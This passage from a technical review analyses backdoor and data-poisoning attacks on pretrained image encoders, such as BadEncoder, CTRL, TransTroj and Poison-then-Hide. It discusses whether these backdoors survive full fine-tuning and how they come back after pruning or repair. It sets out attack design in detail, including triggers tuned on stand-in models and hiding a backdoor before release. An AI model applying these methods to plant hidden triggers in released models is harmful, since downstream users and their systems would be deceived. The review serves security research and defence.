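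But these plots cover only one attack, and the other results don't follow a consistent pattern. If lower poisoning rates cause more mixing and mixing protects the backdoor, then a larger share of the original ASR should survive at lower rates. The table shows that share after full fine-tuning with a new classifier, calculated from Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. Label-Consistent poisons only images that already have the target label, while SSBA gives each image its own faint trigger.

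| Attack | Poisoning rate 5% | Poisoning rate 1% | Poisoning rate 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-Consistent | 60% | 91% | 96% |
| Blended | 61% | 62% | 54% |
| SSBA | 45% | 26% | 13% |

Only Label-Consistent behaves as predicted, and SSBA does the opposite. The model and dataset matter at least as much. The same kind of fine-tuning left an average ASR of 67.0% with a ResNet-18 on traffic signs and 1.9% with a pretrained vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos.

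BadEncoder, which barely survived one epoch of fine-tuning, is harder to explain with the hypothesis. It shows that having similar features at the end of pretraining isn't enough to protect a backdoor.

Survival may depend on whether the encoder also computes those features in the same way. If the trigger and the Rottweiler produce identical outputs at some layer, fine-tuning only the layers after it can't separate them, because those layers receive the same input for both. Fine-tuning the earlier layers can, since they still process the trigger and the dog differently. BadEncoder's loss only controls the final features, so the trigger and the target might not produce matching outputs until very late in the network.

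CTRL may mix triggered images with the target class in earlier layers than BadEncoder does. When Li and colleagues cut off a contrastively poisoned encoder at different depths, they found this mixing at every depth. But the trigger rarely fooled a classifier attached to the encoder at the shallowest cut, so the overlap there must be far from complete. A fair comparison of the two attacks would need the same measurement on BadEncoder, which neither group reports.

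Neither group showed how full fine-tuning changes the features of an encoder backdoored through poisoned, unlabeled data. The "fine-tuning" test in Li and colleagues' 2023 paper trains only a classifier, and Sha and colleagues report ASR and accuracy for BadEncoder but not how its features moved. Measuring the angle between the trigger and the target class before and after fine-tuning would be more useful than reporting another ASR. If the angle stays small while the ASR falls, the ordinary features have probably become stronger than the trigger. An attacker may then only need a stronger trigger, but that won't help if the angle approaches 90 degrees.

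## How much do the downstream dataset and the number of labels matter?

A data-poisoning attacker picks the target class before pretraining, and the victim picks the downstream classes afterward. If the target isn't among them, the attacker can still cause errors but can't choose which class the model predicts. With the encoder frozen, training on ten times as many labeled examples increased one attack's average effect by 30% to 81%, depending on the pretraining method. Under full fine-tuning, more labeled examples could have the opposite effect, but published experiments don't settle the question.

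### Is the target class on the victim's list?

In the three-feature example, Rottweilers are still the target, with features (1, 0, 0), and pretraining has moved the trigger to the same point. The victim's task has two classes, laptops at (0, 1, 0) and one other. The classifier scores each class by the inner product between the image's features and that class's typical features. The attacker adds the trigger to a laptop photo.

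| Other downstream class | Typical features | Its score at a = 0.6 (laptop 0.4) | Its score at a = 0.8 (laptop 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rottweiler | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Doberman | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Mug | (0.3, 0, 0.95) | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If the downstream task includes Rottweilers, the attack works as planned. If it has Dobermans instead, the classifier labels the laptop a Doberman. If the only other class is mugs, the weaker trigger does nothing and the stronger one makes the classifier label the laptop a mug, because in this example mugs have slightly more in common with Rottweilers than laptops do. An attacker who had never seen the task could not have predicted this result.

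In all three cases the trigger moves the photo's features to the same place. Only the victim's class list differs.

### New photos of the same classes

When both datasets contain the target class, using downstream photos from a different source seems to weaken the attack little. Sun and colleagues tested BLTO with CIFAR-10 for pretraining and STL10 as the downstream dataset. With each pretraining method, ASR was one to four points higher than when CIFAR-10 was also the downstream dataset, although clean accuracy was 10 to 13 points lower.

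They describe the two datasets as having no overlap, which may be true of the images, but the datasets share most of their classes, including the target, "truck". The test therefore uses new photos of familiar classes and provides little evidence about new classes.

An attack may miss its target class even when that class is among the downstream labels, if the labels also include similar classes, as the full ImageNet does for Rottweiler. Saha and colleagues name Rottweiler last among the five dog breeds that were the most common wrong labels there. If they ordered the breeds by frequency, as in their list for cats, each of the other four received at least as many patched images as Rottweiler's 1,013. The five breeds together would then account for more than 5,000 errors on a test set of 50,000 images, at least five times the target's false-positive count.

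Their experiment with cats shows how hard it is to predict which similar class will get the most false positives. Although they patched the same share of each of the ten kinds of cat, "Egyptian cat" had 1,538 false positives, compared with 608 for "tabby cat" and 561 for "tiger cat". Only five of the ten most common wrong labels were kinds of cat.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a filter to detect an animal where there is none can accept any breed of dog, but one who wants a car to recognize a particular speed limit sign probably can't accept a similar sign.

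### What to measure when there is no target

The ASR has no meaning if the classifier can't output the target class. The natural substitute is the loss of accuracy on triggered images, but any patch or pattern causes some loss, so the clean encoder's loss has to come off:

excess loss = (clean accuracy − triggered accuracy, poisoned encoder) − (clean accuracy − triggered accuracy, clean encoder)

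Saha and colleagues report accuracy with and without the patch, on both poisoned and clean encoders, for their untargeted attack, in which they patched a random 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images. The patch lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points on the poisoned MoCo v2 encoders, from 49.4% to 41.7%, and by 3.7 points on the clean encoder, from 50.3% to 46.6%. The excess loss is 4.0 points, so nearly half of the drop on the poisoned encoders would have happened without any poison.

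Most of that average effect comes from one of the five patches. With that patch, accuracy on patched images was 46.5% for the clean encoder and 30.6% for the poisoned one. With another, the poisoned encoder did as well as the clean one.

Accuracy doesn't show which wrong labels triggered images receive, and that determines what an attacker can do with the errors. It helps to also report the share of triggered images that receive the most common wrong label. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* reports something close to this pair, giving accuracy on triggered images and the ASR for whichever class the trigger favors. But choosing the class after seeing the results tends to make the attack look stronger. A fair baseline would give the clean encoder the same advantage by using its own most common wrong label.

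### CTRL's transfer test

Li and colleagues tested how CTRL, their faint frequency pattern, carries over to a different dataset. They pretrained an encoder on one dataset, trained only the classifier on another, and measured how much the trigger lowered accuracy, since the two datasets usually have different classes. When they pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, the classifier got 55.7% of clean images right and 20.5% of triggered ones.

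The poison probably caused most of the 35-point loss, though its share is unclear. Li and colleagues describe their figure as showing the backdoored model's accuracy, and their discussion gives no result for a clean encoder with the same trigger. In Saha and colleagues' main tests, visible patches lowered the accuracy of clean encoders by three to seven points. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so it could do more damage than a patch, but it would have to do several times more to explain the whole loss.

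The accuracy of 20.5% also fits two very different attacks. Suppose that the trigger overwhelms a share q of the images and leaves the others as they were, with 55.7% of them classified correctly. If the classifier gives every overwhelmed image the same label, 10% of those labels are right by accident, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. If it labels them at random, 10% are right again. In both cases the accuracy is

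0.557·(1 − q) + 0.1·q

which equals 0.205 when q is about 0.77. So the attacker may be able to push about three images in four into one predictable class, or only to scramble them.

Results in the opposite direction suggest that the errors are at least partly predictable. When the pretraining target was "truck" and the downstream dataset had no such class, the classifier tended to label triggered images as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". Those are CIFAR-100 classes and "truck" is a CIFAR-10 class, so the encoder must have been pretrained on CIFAR-10 and used on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues don't say how many images received each label. Their accuracy figures and class names therefore come from different experiments, and they don't report both for any one encoder.

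There is even less evidence for downstream datasets with no similar class. Li and colleagues also list GTSRB, which contains traffic signs, as a downstream dataset for these tests, but they give no numbers for it in their discussion. All of these transfer tests kept the encoder frozen, and none of the studies measured a poisoned encoder's excess loss after full fine-tuning on a task without the target class.

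### BLTO's "unseen data" test

Sun and colleagues test what they call transferability on unseen data, but the unseen data are part of the pretraining set, so the test doesn't fill this gap. The attacker poisons CIFAR-10 images, and the victim pretrains on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The poisoning rate stays at 1% of the whole mixture.

| Share of CIFAR-10 in the mixture | Clean accuracy of the poisoned encoder | ASR |
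| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 71.8% | 99.4% |
| 25% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 89.6% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 91.3% |

The downstream task appears to be CIFAR-10 throughout, as in the other default tests, so it always includes the class "truck". Testing transfer would have required keeping one poisoned encoder and changing the downstream dataset, ideally to one without trucks.

The mixture test addresses a different problem, that an attacker has never seen most of the images in a web-scale collection. The attack worked at least as well when 99% of the images came from elsewhere. However, the poisoned images were the only CIFAR-10 images in that mixture, so the encoder never saw a clean CIFAR-10 truck, which may have helped the attacker.

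Still, the high success rates are weak evidence about poisoning, because BLTO's triggers often work on CIFAR-10 even without a backdoor, and the mixture test has no clean encoder for comparison.

### An attacker who releases the encoder can choose a downstream class

BadEncoder avoids the problem of missing classes by tying the trigger to a picture rather than to a class in the pretraining data. Jia and colleagues attacked an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, which contains no traffic signs. Using one picture of a priority sign as the target, they reached an ASR of 98.6% on GTSRB, compared with a baseline of 2.8%. They also attacked three tasks through one encoder, with a differently colored square as the trigger for each. The success rates were 93.4% on GTSRB and 100% on both SVHN and STL10.

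This attacker still depends on how the victim's classifier labels the chosen picture. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photos from the internet, one at a time, with STL10 as the downstream task. The attack success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, and the classifiers had recognized only the first photo as a truck. The 0.2% rate is well below the clean encoder's 10%, probably because the classifier put the triggered images in the same wrong class as the photo. Using all three photos together brought the success rate back to 99.2%, so an attacker can easily avoid this problem.

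The downstream data can also change how strong the trigger has to be. For GTSRB, BadEncoder needed a trigger of about 10 by 10 pixels when the encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10, but only 3 by 3 when it was pretrained on STL10. *GhostEncoder* describes another attack on released encoders, which hides its trigger in the image as a watermark. The paper reports that the watermark must be stronger when the downstream data are closer to the pretraining data, so the attack used a stronger one for STL10 than for GTSRB and SVHN.

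One possible reason is that an encoder produces stronger features for familiar kinds of images, and the trigger has to compete with them, as it does with the laptop features in the example. But BadEncoder doesn't follow that pattern. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, it needed the 10-by-10 square for traffic signs and only a 5-by-5 one for STL10, which is far more like CIFAR-10. The similarity of the datasets alone doesn't predict how strong a trigger the attacker needs.

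### More labels with a frozen encoder

Saha and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1% and 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels, or roughly 13 and 130 images per class. The table gives averages over the same ten pairs of target and patch. The last column, calculated from the counts and accuracies they reported, is the share of errors on patched images in which the classifier chose the target class.

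| Pretraining method | Labels | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Accuracy on patched images, poisoned encoder | Errors that go to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 23 | 461 | 42.5% | 16% |
| MoCo v2 | 10% | 19 | 606 | 51.0% | 25% |
| BYOL | 1% | 15 | 1,442 | 38.9% | 47% |
| BYOL | 10% | 17 | 1,872 | 40.2% | 63% |
| MSF | 1% | 13 | 830 | 39.6% | 27% |
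| MSF | 10% | 14 | 1,491 | 40.6% | 50% |

More labels made the attack stronger with every method. The number of false positives above the clean baseline grew by 34% for MoCo v2, 30% for BYOL and 81% for MSF. The clean encoders' counts barely changed, so the extra false positives come from the backdoor.

Accuracy on patched images rose along with the number classified as the target. Both can rise because, with few labels, many patched images end up in classes that are neither correct nor the target. A better classifier moves some of these to the correct class and others to the target. Total errors fall slightly, and a larger share of them are the ones the attacker wanted.

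The example suggests how this could happen. With 13 photos per class and hundreds of features, many different classifiers fit the training photos equally well. One of them might recognize Rottweilers partly by the grass in the background. If the third feature stands for grass, its weights for the Rottweiler class might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). A laptop photo with the trigger at a = 0.6 has the features (0.6, 0.4, 0), so its Rottweiler score is 0.36. This is below its laptop score of 0.4, so the attack fails. With more photos, some of them indoors, the classifier learns to rely less on grass. If the weights become (0.95, 0, 0.3), the Rottweiler score rises to 0.57 and the attack succeeds, because the better classifier relies more on the feature that identifies Rottweilers, and the poisoned encoder gives that same feature to the trigger.

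Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CTRL. When they increased the number of labeled CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy and ASR rose, and the results varied less between runs. With SimSiam, the ASR was steady at about 75% by 50 images per class. In their account, more labeled examples make the classifier more likely to connect the region around the triggered images with the target label.

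More labels can also work against the attacker, because the classifier gets better at recognizing laptops too. In Saha and colleagues' results, false positives rose with more labels for 23 of the 30 combinations of target and method. They fell for the other seven, including from 916 to 429 for BYOL with "ambulance" as the target.

The largest increases suggest that experiments with few labels can understate a backdoor or miss it. With MSF and "goose", the patch produced 607 false positives at 1% of the labels and 3,379 at 10%, or 12% and 68% of the non-target test images. With MSF and "Rottweiler", the count rose from 14, no more than on a clean encoder, to 382. If the classifiers at both label fractions used the same poisoned encoders, as the description suggests, the 1% test for "Rottweiler" missed a backdoor already in the encoder.

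### More labels or more training?

The comparison between 1% and 10% changes the amount of training as well as the number of labels. Saha and colleagues report one number of epochs for each method, 40 for the classifiers on MoCo v2 and MSF and 500 for those on BYOL. If they used the same number at 1% and 10%, the classifiers with ten times the labels also got about ten times the updates. A classifier trained for 40 epochs on 1,300 images may not have trained for long enough.

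BYOL makes it less likely that this explains everything. With 1% of the labels, its classifier processed about 650,000 images, counting repeats. The MoCo v2 classifier processed about 520,000 with 10% of the labels. The BYOL classifier on 1% had therefore already had plenty of training, and yet its false positives still rose by 30% with more labels. (The two used different optimizers, so the comparison is rough.)

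Jia and colleagues varied the classifier's training time and kept the labels fixed. On STL10, BadEncoder's ASR was 99.96% after 100 epochs, 99.80% after 300 and 99.73% after 500. Longer training made almost no difference, but the ASR was already so close to 100% that it could hardly have risen.

BadEncoder can work without any downstream labels. CLIP can classify images without downstream training by comparing an image's features with those of a sentence such as "A photo of a truck". With a backdoored CLIP image encoder, the ASR was between 99.8% and 100% on three tasks. The SVHN result is weaker evidence because the classifier was right on only about 11% of clean images and the baseline was 53.6%. On GTSRB the baseline was 2.0%, so the backdoor caused almost all of the effect. The number of labels seems to matter mainly when the attack leaves triggered images near a decision boundary, as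 data poisoning often does.

### Could more labels weaken the attack under full fine-tuning?

When the victim trains the whole network, more labels can still improve the classifier in the way that helps the attacker. They also usually mean more updates to the encoder, because people tend to set the number of epochs, so the number of updates grows with the dataset. Sha and colleagues set 200 epochs for whole-model fine-tuning. At that setting, training on the 73,257 images of SVHN takes about 14 times as many updates as training on the 5,000 labeled images of STL10.

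The table shows the effect for CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 512.

| Labeled images | Updates in 20 epochs | Epochs needed for 200 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 20 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 1,960 | about 2 |

If the ASR fell from the top row to the bottom row after 20 epochs, either the extra labels or the extra updates could be the cause.

There are two reasons to expect the number of labels to matter even when the number of updates is fixed. First, a network that sees the same 500 images 200 times will probably memorize them, after which the gradients shrink and the encoder nearly stops changing. With 50,000 images, it keeps training on new ones. Second, the images determine which parts of the encoder can change. In the simplified linear model from Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning on 500 CIFAR-10 images leaves the encoder unchanged along most directions in pixel space,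 but 5,000 images may leave no unchanged direction where a trigger could survive. The difference would be smaller in real networks.

The strongest hint that fine-tuning on more clean data removes more of a backdoor comes from a supervised classifier. Sha and colleagues' super-fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor when it used the full set of clean CIFAR-10 images, but not when it used a tenth of them at the same peak learning rate. The run with fewer images may also have had fewer updates, so even this result doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the number of updates.

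No comparable pair of results exists for self-supervised encoders poisoned through their data. Li and colleagues appear to have fully fine-tuned CTRL's encoder with only one label count, and Saha and colleagues report results for their fully fine-tuned masked autoencoder only with 1% of the labels. A search found no experiments that vary the number of labels while holding the number of updates fixed.

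Jin and colleagues separately varied the amount of data and the training time for the attacker's stand-in models, not the victim's. The ASR averaged 50.8% with five ordinary stand-ins, 38.3% when the stand-ins had trained on only 10% of SVHN, and 25.8% when they had trained for only 250 steps. Both changes made the stand-ins a poorer approximation of real fine-tuning. These results don't show what happens when the victim has fewer labels.

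The missing experiment would take fairly little compute because it needs no new pretraining. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of defenses, reused clean and poisoned checkpoints from earlier work on five attacks, including CTRL, BadEncoder and the patch attack. An experimenter could fully fine-tune copies of one poisoned and one clean encoder on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labeled images, once for 20 epochs and once for 200 updates at each size. The length of the learning-rate schedule should match the number of updates. Linear probes on the same three labeled sets would show how much of any change comes from the classifier alone.

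If the ASR falls with more labels only when the number of epochs is fixed, the extra updates cause the drop. If it also falls when every run gets 200 updates, the variety of the images matters too. The runs with 500 labels would need several random samples of images, since Li and colleagues found that CTRL's results vary most when labels are few.

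## Can a backdoor be built to survive full fine-tuning?

A backdoor can be built to survive full fine-tuning, at least by an attacker who controls the encoder's weights. The attacker has that control in all the attacks with strong results here. The most successful of them, TransTroj (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*), still worked on at least 91% of triggered images after full fine-tuning on each of six downstream datasets.

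Earlier attacks mostly relied on the victim leaving part of the network alone.

### Hiding in layers the victim doesn't train

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced Latent Backdoor. The attacker publishes a "teacher" network, and the victim copies it, replaces the final layer and retrains the last few layers. The attack makes triggered images match the target class at an inner layer instead of at the output. If the victim freezes the network up to and including that layer, training the later layers can't separate triggered images from images of the target class. The attacker can recommend which layers to freeze in the model's documentation.

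When the victim retrained only the last one or two layers, the ASR was 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. Jin and colleagues say the attack's ASR falls from 99% to 0% when the victim tunes all layers, but in the original experiments, tuning fewer layers could be enough. With the backdoor in layer 14 of a 16-layer face recognition network, the ASR fell to 0% as soon as the victim tuned any earlier layer.

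Moving the backdoor to an earlier layer would help it survive full fine-tuning, but Yao and colleagues found that this made the attack much weaker. Early layers produce so many numbers (about 25,000 in the face network) that their optimization often failed to make the trigger match the target. They think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) puts the backdoor in the network's structure instead of its weights, using an activation function that responds strongly to the trigger. Retraining German traffic-sign models on Belgian signs weakened two backdoors stored in the weights but had no effect on this one. The attack should only threaten people who run the attacker's model code, since someone who loads the weights into their own standard network doesn't get the altered function.

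### Giving the trigger a fixed output

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proposed NeuBA, which trains the encoder to output a preset vector whenever a trigger is present. The attacker doesn't need to know the downstream task, because any classifier the victim trains will assign some label to that vector, and the attacker can find out which one by testing the trigger. The researchers chose rare patterns as triggers because they expected fine-tuning to leave the response alone if nothing like the trigger appeared in the downstream images.

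After fine-tuning, NeuBA reached a 100% attack success rate on three two-class image tasks. But Zhang and colleagues used six triggers and five fine-tuning runs and reported the best result for each label, so an attacker can't count on any particular trigger working that well.

NeuBA did worse when Wang and colleagues extended it to tasks with 10 to 256 classes. After full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 56–82% with a vision transformer and 3–14% with a ResNet-18. In one test, the rate fell from 97.3% after two epochs to 46.3% after twelve, so an early measurement can make a backdoor look much more durable than it is.

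The gap between the two networks might be related to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics that fine-tuning can update. ResNets use it, but standard vision transformers don't. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) presents DeferBad, an attack designed to exploit these updates. It suppresses a backdoor in the last layers and leaves traces of it in the earlier ones. According to the paper, fine-tuning then disrupts the suppression and reactivates the backdoor, even if the user updates only the batch statistics.

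### Starting with a trigger that resembles the target

Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erases backdoors triggered by ordinary patches because nothing in the downstream data maintains them. TransTroj therefore first searches for a faint pattern that already gives images target-like features on a clean encoder. If the trigger shares features with dogs, for example, the victim's own dog photos should help preserve the backdoor. The attacker then trains the encoder to bring the features of triggered images even closer to the target's. This requires a few web photos of the target class and a collection of unlabeled images, but no downstream data.

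They fine-tuned every model for 20 epochs. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the six downstream datasets.

| Encoder | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 1.0–81.3% | 2.9–13.7% | 98.7–100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.8–75.1% | 48.7–63.9% | 91.5–100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1–0.4% | 56.3–82.0% | 99.4–100% |

BadEncoder partly survived fine-tuning on some datasets here, although Sha and colleagues saw it collapse within one epoch. With VGG-11, its ASR was 75% on Oxford-IIIT Pet (3,680 training images), 59% on Caltech 101 (about 6,900) and 34% on Caltech 256 (about 23,800). It was below 10% on the three datasets with more than 39,000 images. Every run lasted 20 epochs, so larger datasets also meant more updates, and the results fit the idea that longer training on more labels erases more of a backdoor. But the smaller datasets are also more like ImageNet, on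 which the encoders were pretrained, and this similarity could also explain the higher ASRs. Caltech 101 breaks the pattern with ResNet-18, where the ASR was 1.0%.

The three encoders in the table came from supervised pretraining. Wang and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which learned from captioned images. On three datasets, the ASR was 100% for a classifier on the frozen encoder and between 98.9% and 100% after full fine-tuning. The ASR with the encoder frozen was therefore a close estimate of the ASR after full fine-tuning.

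These results lack an important baseline, though. The attacker picks the trigger because a clean encoder already responds to it, so the trigger might also work on a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it does. If it often does, part of TransTroj's durability comes from a pattern that causes image classifiers in general to make errors, and the attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the encoder to use it.

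They tried the same training with other triggers. Random noise reached an ASR of at most 19.6%. A patch reached 68.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 6.3% on Caltech 256, and a sinusoidal stripe pattern reached only 1.4% on CIFAR-100 but 90.6% on Caltech 101. They conclude that none of these triggers achieves a high ASR, but the stripes did on Caltech 101. So an ordinary trigger sometimes survives, but the attacker can't tell in advance on which dataset.

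### Rehearsing the victim's fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to prepare the backdoor for the victim's later training. Jin and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. Hibernated Backdoor (2022) aligns the clean and backdoor gradients, so that the victim's clean training steps should also strengthen the backdoor. Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB), a 2025 method for language models, optimizes the weights so that the backdoor appears after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues believe both methods depend on a downstream task similar to the pretraining task.

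The Poison-then-Hide attack has three stages. First, the attacker fine-tunes several stand-in models and looks for a trigger that works on them but not on the original encoder. Second, the attacker trains the encoder on the downstream task and the backdoor together. Third, the attacker trains the encoder to stop responding to the trigger, then publishes the encoder. The word "poison" is a little misleading because the attacker poisons only their own training data and controls the whole process.

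Jin and colleagues used six datasets and four encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2). In the main tests, the attacker and the victim had different images from the same dataset. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite scenes with 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target class.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
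| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison-then-Hide | 92.2% | 99.5% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| FAB | 2.8% | 97.3% | 22.4% | 93.0% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 68.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 93.1% |
| NeuBA | 7.5% | 97.8% | 7.5% | 92.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

For Poison-then-Hide, "before" means before the hiding stage. The encoder that the attacker publishes has an ASR of 0.01%, so even a user who knew the trigger and tried it on that encoder would see no sign of a backdoor.

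Three attacks start with an ASR above 97%, and only one of them stays high. I think the ASR before fine-tuning doesn't predict the ASR afterward, but the NeuBA and FAB results are poor evidence for this. NeuBA has no chosen target, so its "ASR" counts every wrong answer on a triggered image, and before fine-tuning the model was already wrong on about 92% of clean images. Afterward, it was wrong on 7.4% of clean images and 7.5% of triggered ones, so the trigger had essentially no effect. Before fine-tuning, FAB scored close to what a classifier would score by labeling every image a parking lot, which is an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of about 2.2%.

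A comparison of triggers within Poison-then-Hide supports the lesson better. Jin and colleagues repeated the attack with Gaussian noise, a sinusoidal pattern and Latent Backdoor's trigger, all limited to the same small change per pixel. These triggers could also reach a high ASR during poisoning, but clean fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Only the trigger optimized on the stand-in models kept a high ASR.

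Poison-then-Hide's lead over the other attacks is much smaller in some other settings. With ResNet-18 on SVHN, its ASR after fine-tuning was 54.1%, compared with 53.8% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.3% for FAB. With ResNet-50 on Camelyon17 tumor images, all three scored between 97% and 98%. With CLIP on RESISC, however, Poison-then-Hide reached 60.4%, while the other three targeted attacks stayed near 2%, which is chance level.

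The attack also works when the victim's images come from a different source. Jin and colleagues prepared the attack on RESISC, then had the victim fine-tune on UC Merced, another set of aerial scenes that includes parking lots. The flip rate, which counts only images that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added but not otherwise, was 87.5% with ResNet-50, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2. The attack was weakest on CLIP and DINOv2, the two encoders pretrained without class labels.

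### Does learning the task protect the backdoor?

Jin and colleagues think their backdoor survives because the encoder learns it together with the ordinary downstream task, so both come to use the same features and fine-tuning can't easily remove one without the other. During poisoning, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still around 20%. They saved the encoder at several later points, when the backdoor looked equally strong but clean accuracy differed, and fine-tuned each copy. Copies with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning (r = 0.54).

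The correlation is moderate, accounting for about 29% of the variation in ASR. It could instead be due to longer training on the backdoor, which the more accurate copies probably had. Zhan and colleagues showed that a backdoor can keep getting stronger after its ASR has reached its maximum. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the loss on triggered images fixed and varying only the clean accuracy.

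Learning the task before fine-tuning is not enough to make a backdoor survive. The Hibernated Backdoor model correctly classified 68% of clean RESISC images before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate (ASR) afterward was only 12.3%. Across saved copies of the model, higher clean accuracy went with a slightly lower final ASR (r = −0.46).

The mathematics in the paper covers a different point, namely when a trigger that works on the attacker's stand-in will also work on the victim's model. Let d₀ be the distance between the weights of the two models at the start and d_T the distance after T training steps. Then

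d_T ≤ (1 + ηL)^T · d₀ + (ρ/L) · [(1 + ηL)^T − 1]

Here η is the learning rate, L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, and ρ is the largest difference between the gradients on the attacker's data and on the victim's. If the trigger works on the stand-in by a wide enough margin compared with d_T, it must also work on the victim's model.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If both models start from the same weights, with η = 0.001, L = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.3 after 200 steps and over 1,000 after 1,000 steps, which is too large to be useful. Actual models may stay much closer together than that. The formula still shows that the attacker depends on a small ρ, meaning that the victim's data must move the weights in roughly the same direction as the attacker's data did.

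### When the attacker guesses wrong

The main limit of Poison-then-Hide is that the attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and include the target class in the rehearsal. Even then, the backdoor can fail if the victim's images differ too much from the attacker's. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for the digit 2 using SVHN's photos of house numbers. When the victim also fine-tuned on SVHN, the flip rate was 45.2%. When the victim instead fine-tuned on MNIST's handwritten images of the same ten digits, the flip rate was 0.04%, although the model classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly.

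The 45.2% comes from a test in which the victim's data included images that the attacker had used. This overlap probably didn't help the attacker, since a separate test on RESISC found that overlap weakened the backdoor. That test varied how many of the exact images that the attacker had poisoned were also in the victim's data, now with correct labels. The ASR was 99.7% with none of them and zero with all of them. With a quarter of them, it averaged 47%, but the confidence interval was so wide that some runs must have kept the backdoor and others lost it.

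Like Wang and colleagues, Jin and colleagues give no results for their trigger on a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. But a trigger that could fool such models by itself should still have worked after the victim trained on the overlapping images. Theirs didn't, so the changes to the encoder's weights probably matter a good deal.

Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily protect against the backdoor. One run adapted the ResNet-18 to SVHN with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Only 2.5% of the parameters were trainable, yet the ASR was 55.0%, about the same as after full fine-tuning. One run on one small network is weak evidence, but it shows that the backdoor can activate without fine-tuning every weight.

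### Backdoors that come back after repair

Several repairs seemed to work until the model was trained again. Jin and colleagues applied three repairs to poisoned RESISC models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Pruning removes the channels that respond least to clean images, MIMIC trains the model to imitate a reference encoder, and MARTINI tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to resist it.

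| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after more clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, with a clean reference | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, with a pruned reference | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | 99.9% | 81.5% |

Pruning also cut clean accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%, so a user would have to fine-tune again to get a usable classifier, and that second fine-tuning brought the backdoor back. Pruning the published encoder before the victim's fine-tuning still left an ASR of 60.5% afterward. A low ASR after a repair evidently doesn't mean the backdoor is gone from the weights. MIMIC with a clean reference did best, but a user who has a clean copy of the encoder could use that copy instead.

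TransTroj was also hard to prune. When Wang and colleagues blocked half of the channels in a ResNet-18, the ASR was still 89.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.7%.

The exception is CLIP-Inspector, a method for finding and repairing backdoors in CLIP. Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, and it flagged all five of their poisoned CLIP models. After the repair, the ASR was 2.15%, about chance level for 45 classes, and clean accuracy was 95.1%. They don't report fine-tuning the repaired models further, so it isn't clear whether this backdoor would also return. The method works only on CLIP. Two general detectors, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, missed the backdoor in every published ResNet-50 encoder. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five models, but the true target wasn't among the five classes it ranked most suspicious.

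### Could poisoned data alone do this?

An attacker who can only poison data can't use most of these methods. Hiding the backdoor before release requires access to the weights, and so does training an encoder on the backdoor and the downstream task together. In their overview, Wang and colleagues label two data-poisoning attacks as not durable, but their experiments include neither, so the label is only their judgment.

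The closest test comes from Li and colleagues, who fully fine-tuned a model backdoored with CTRL. The backdoor mostly survived, although they hadn't designed it to. But they fine-tuned on the same dataset they had used for pretraining, and the fine-tuning may have been very short.

Trigger optimization is the part a data-poisoning attacker could most easily copy. The attacker can download a public encoder, fine-tune stand-ins for the victim's model, and search for a trigger that works on all of them, without changing the victim's weights. BLTO already does something similar, though Sun and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in their downstream tests. The attacker might also get the benefit that Jin and colleagues attribute to joint learning, because the encoder learns a backdoor planted during pretraining alongside its ordinary features.

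A direct test would fully fine-tune a BLTO-poisoned encoder and a clean one on a new dataset that contains the target class, then test both models on inputs with the same trigger.

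## How do users adapt encoders in practice, and what survives each method?

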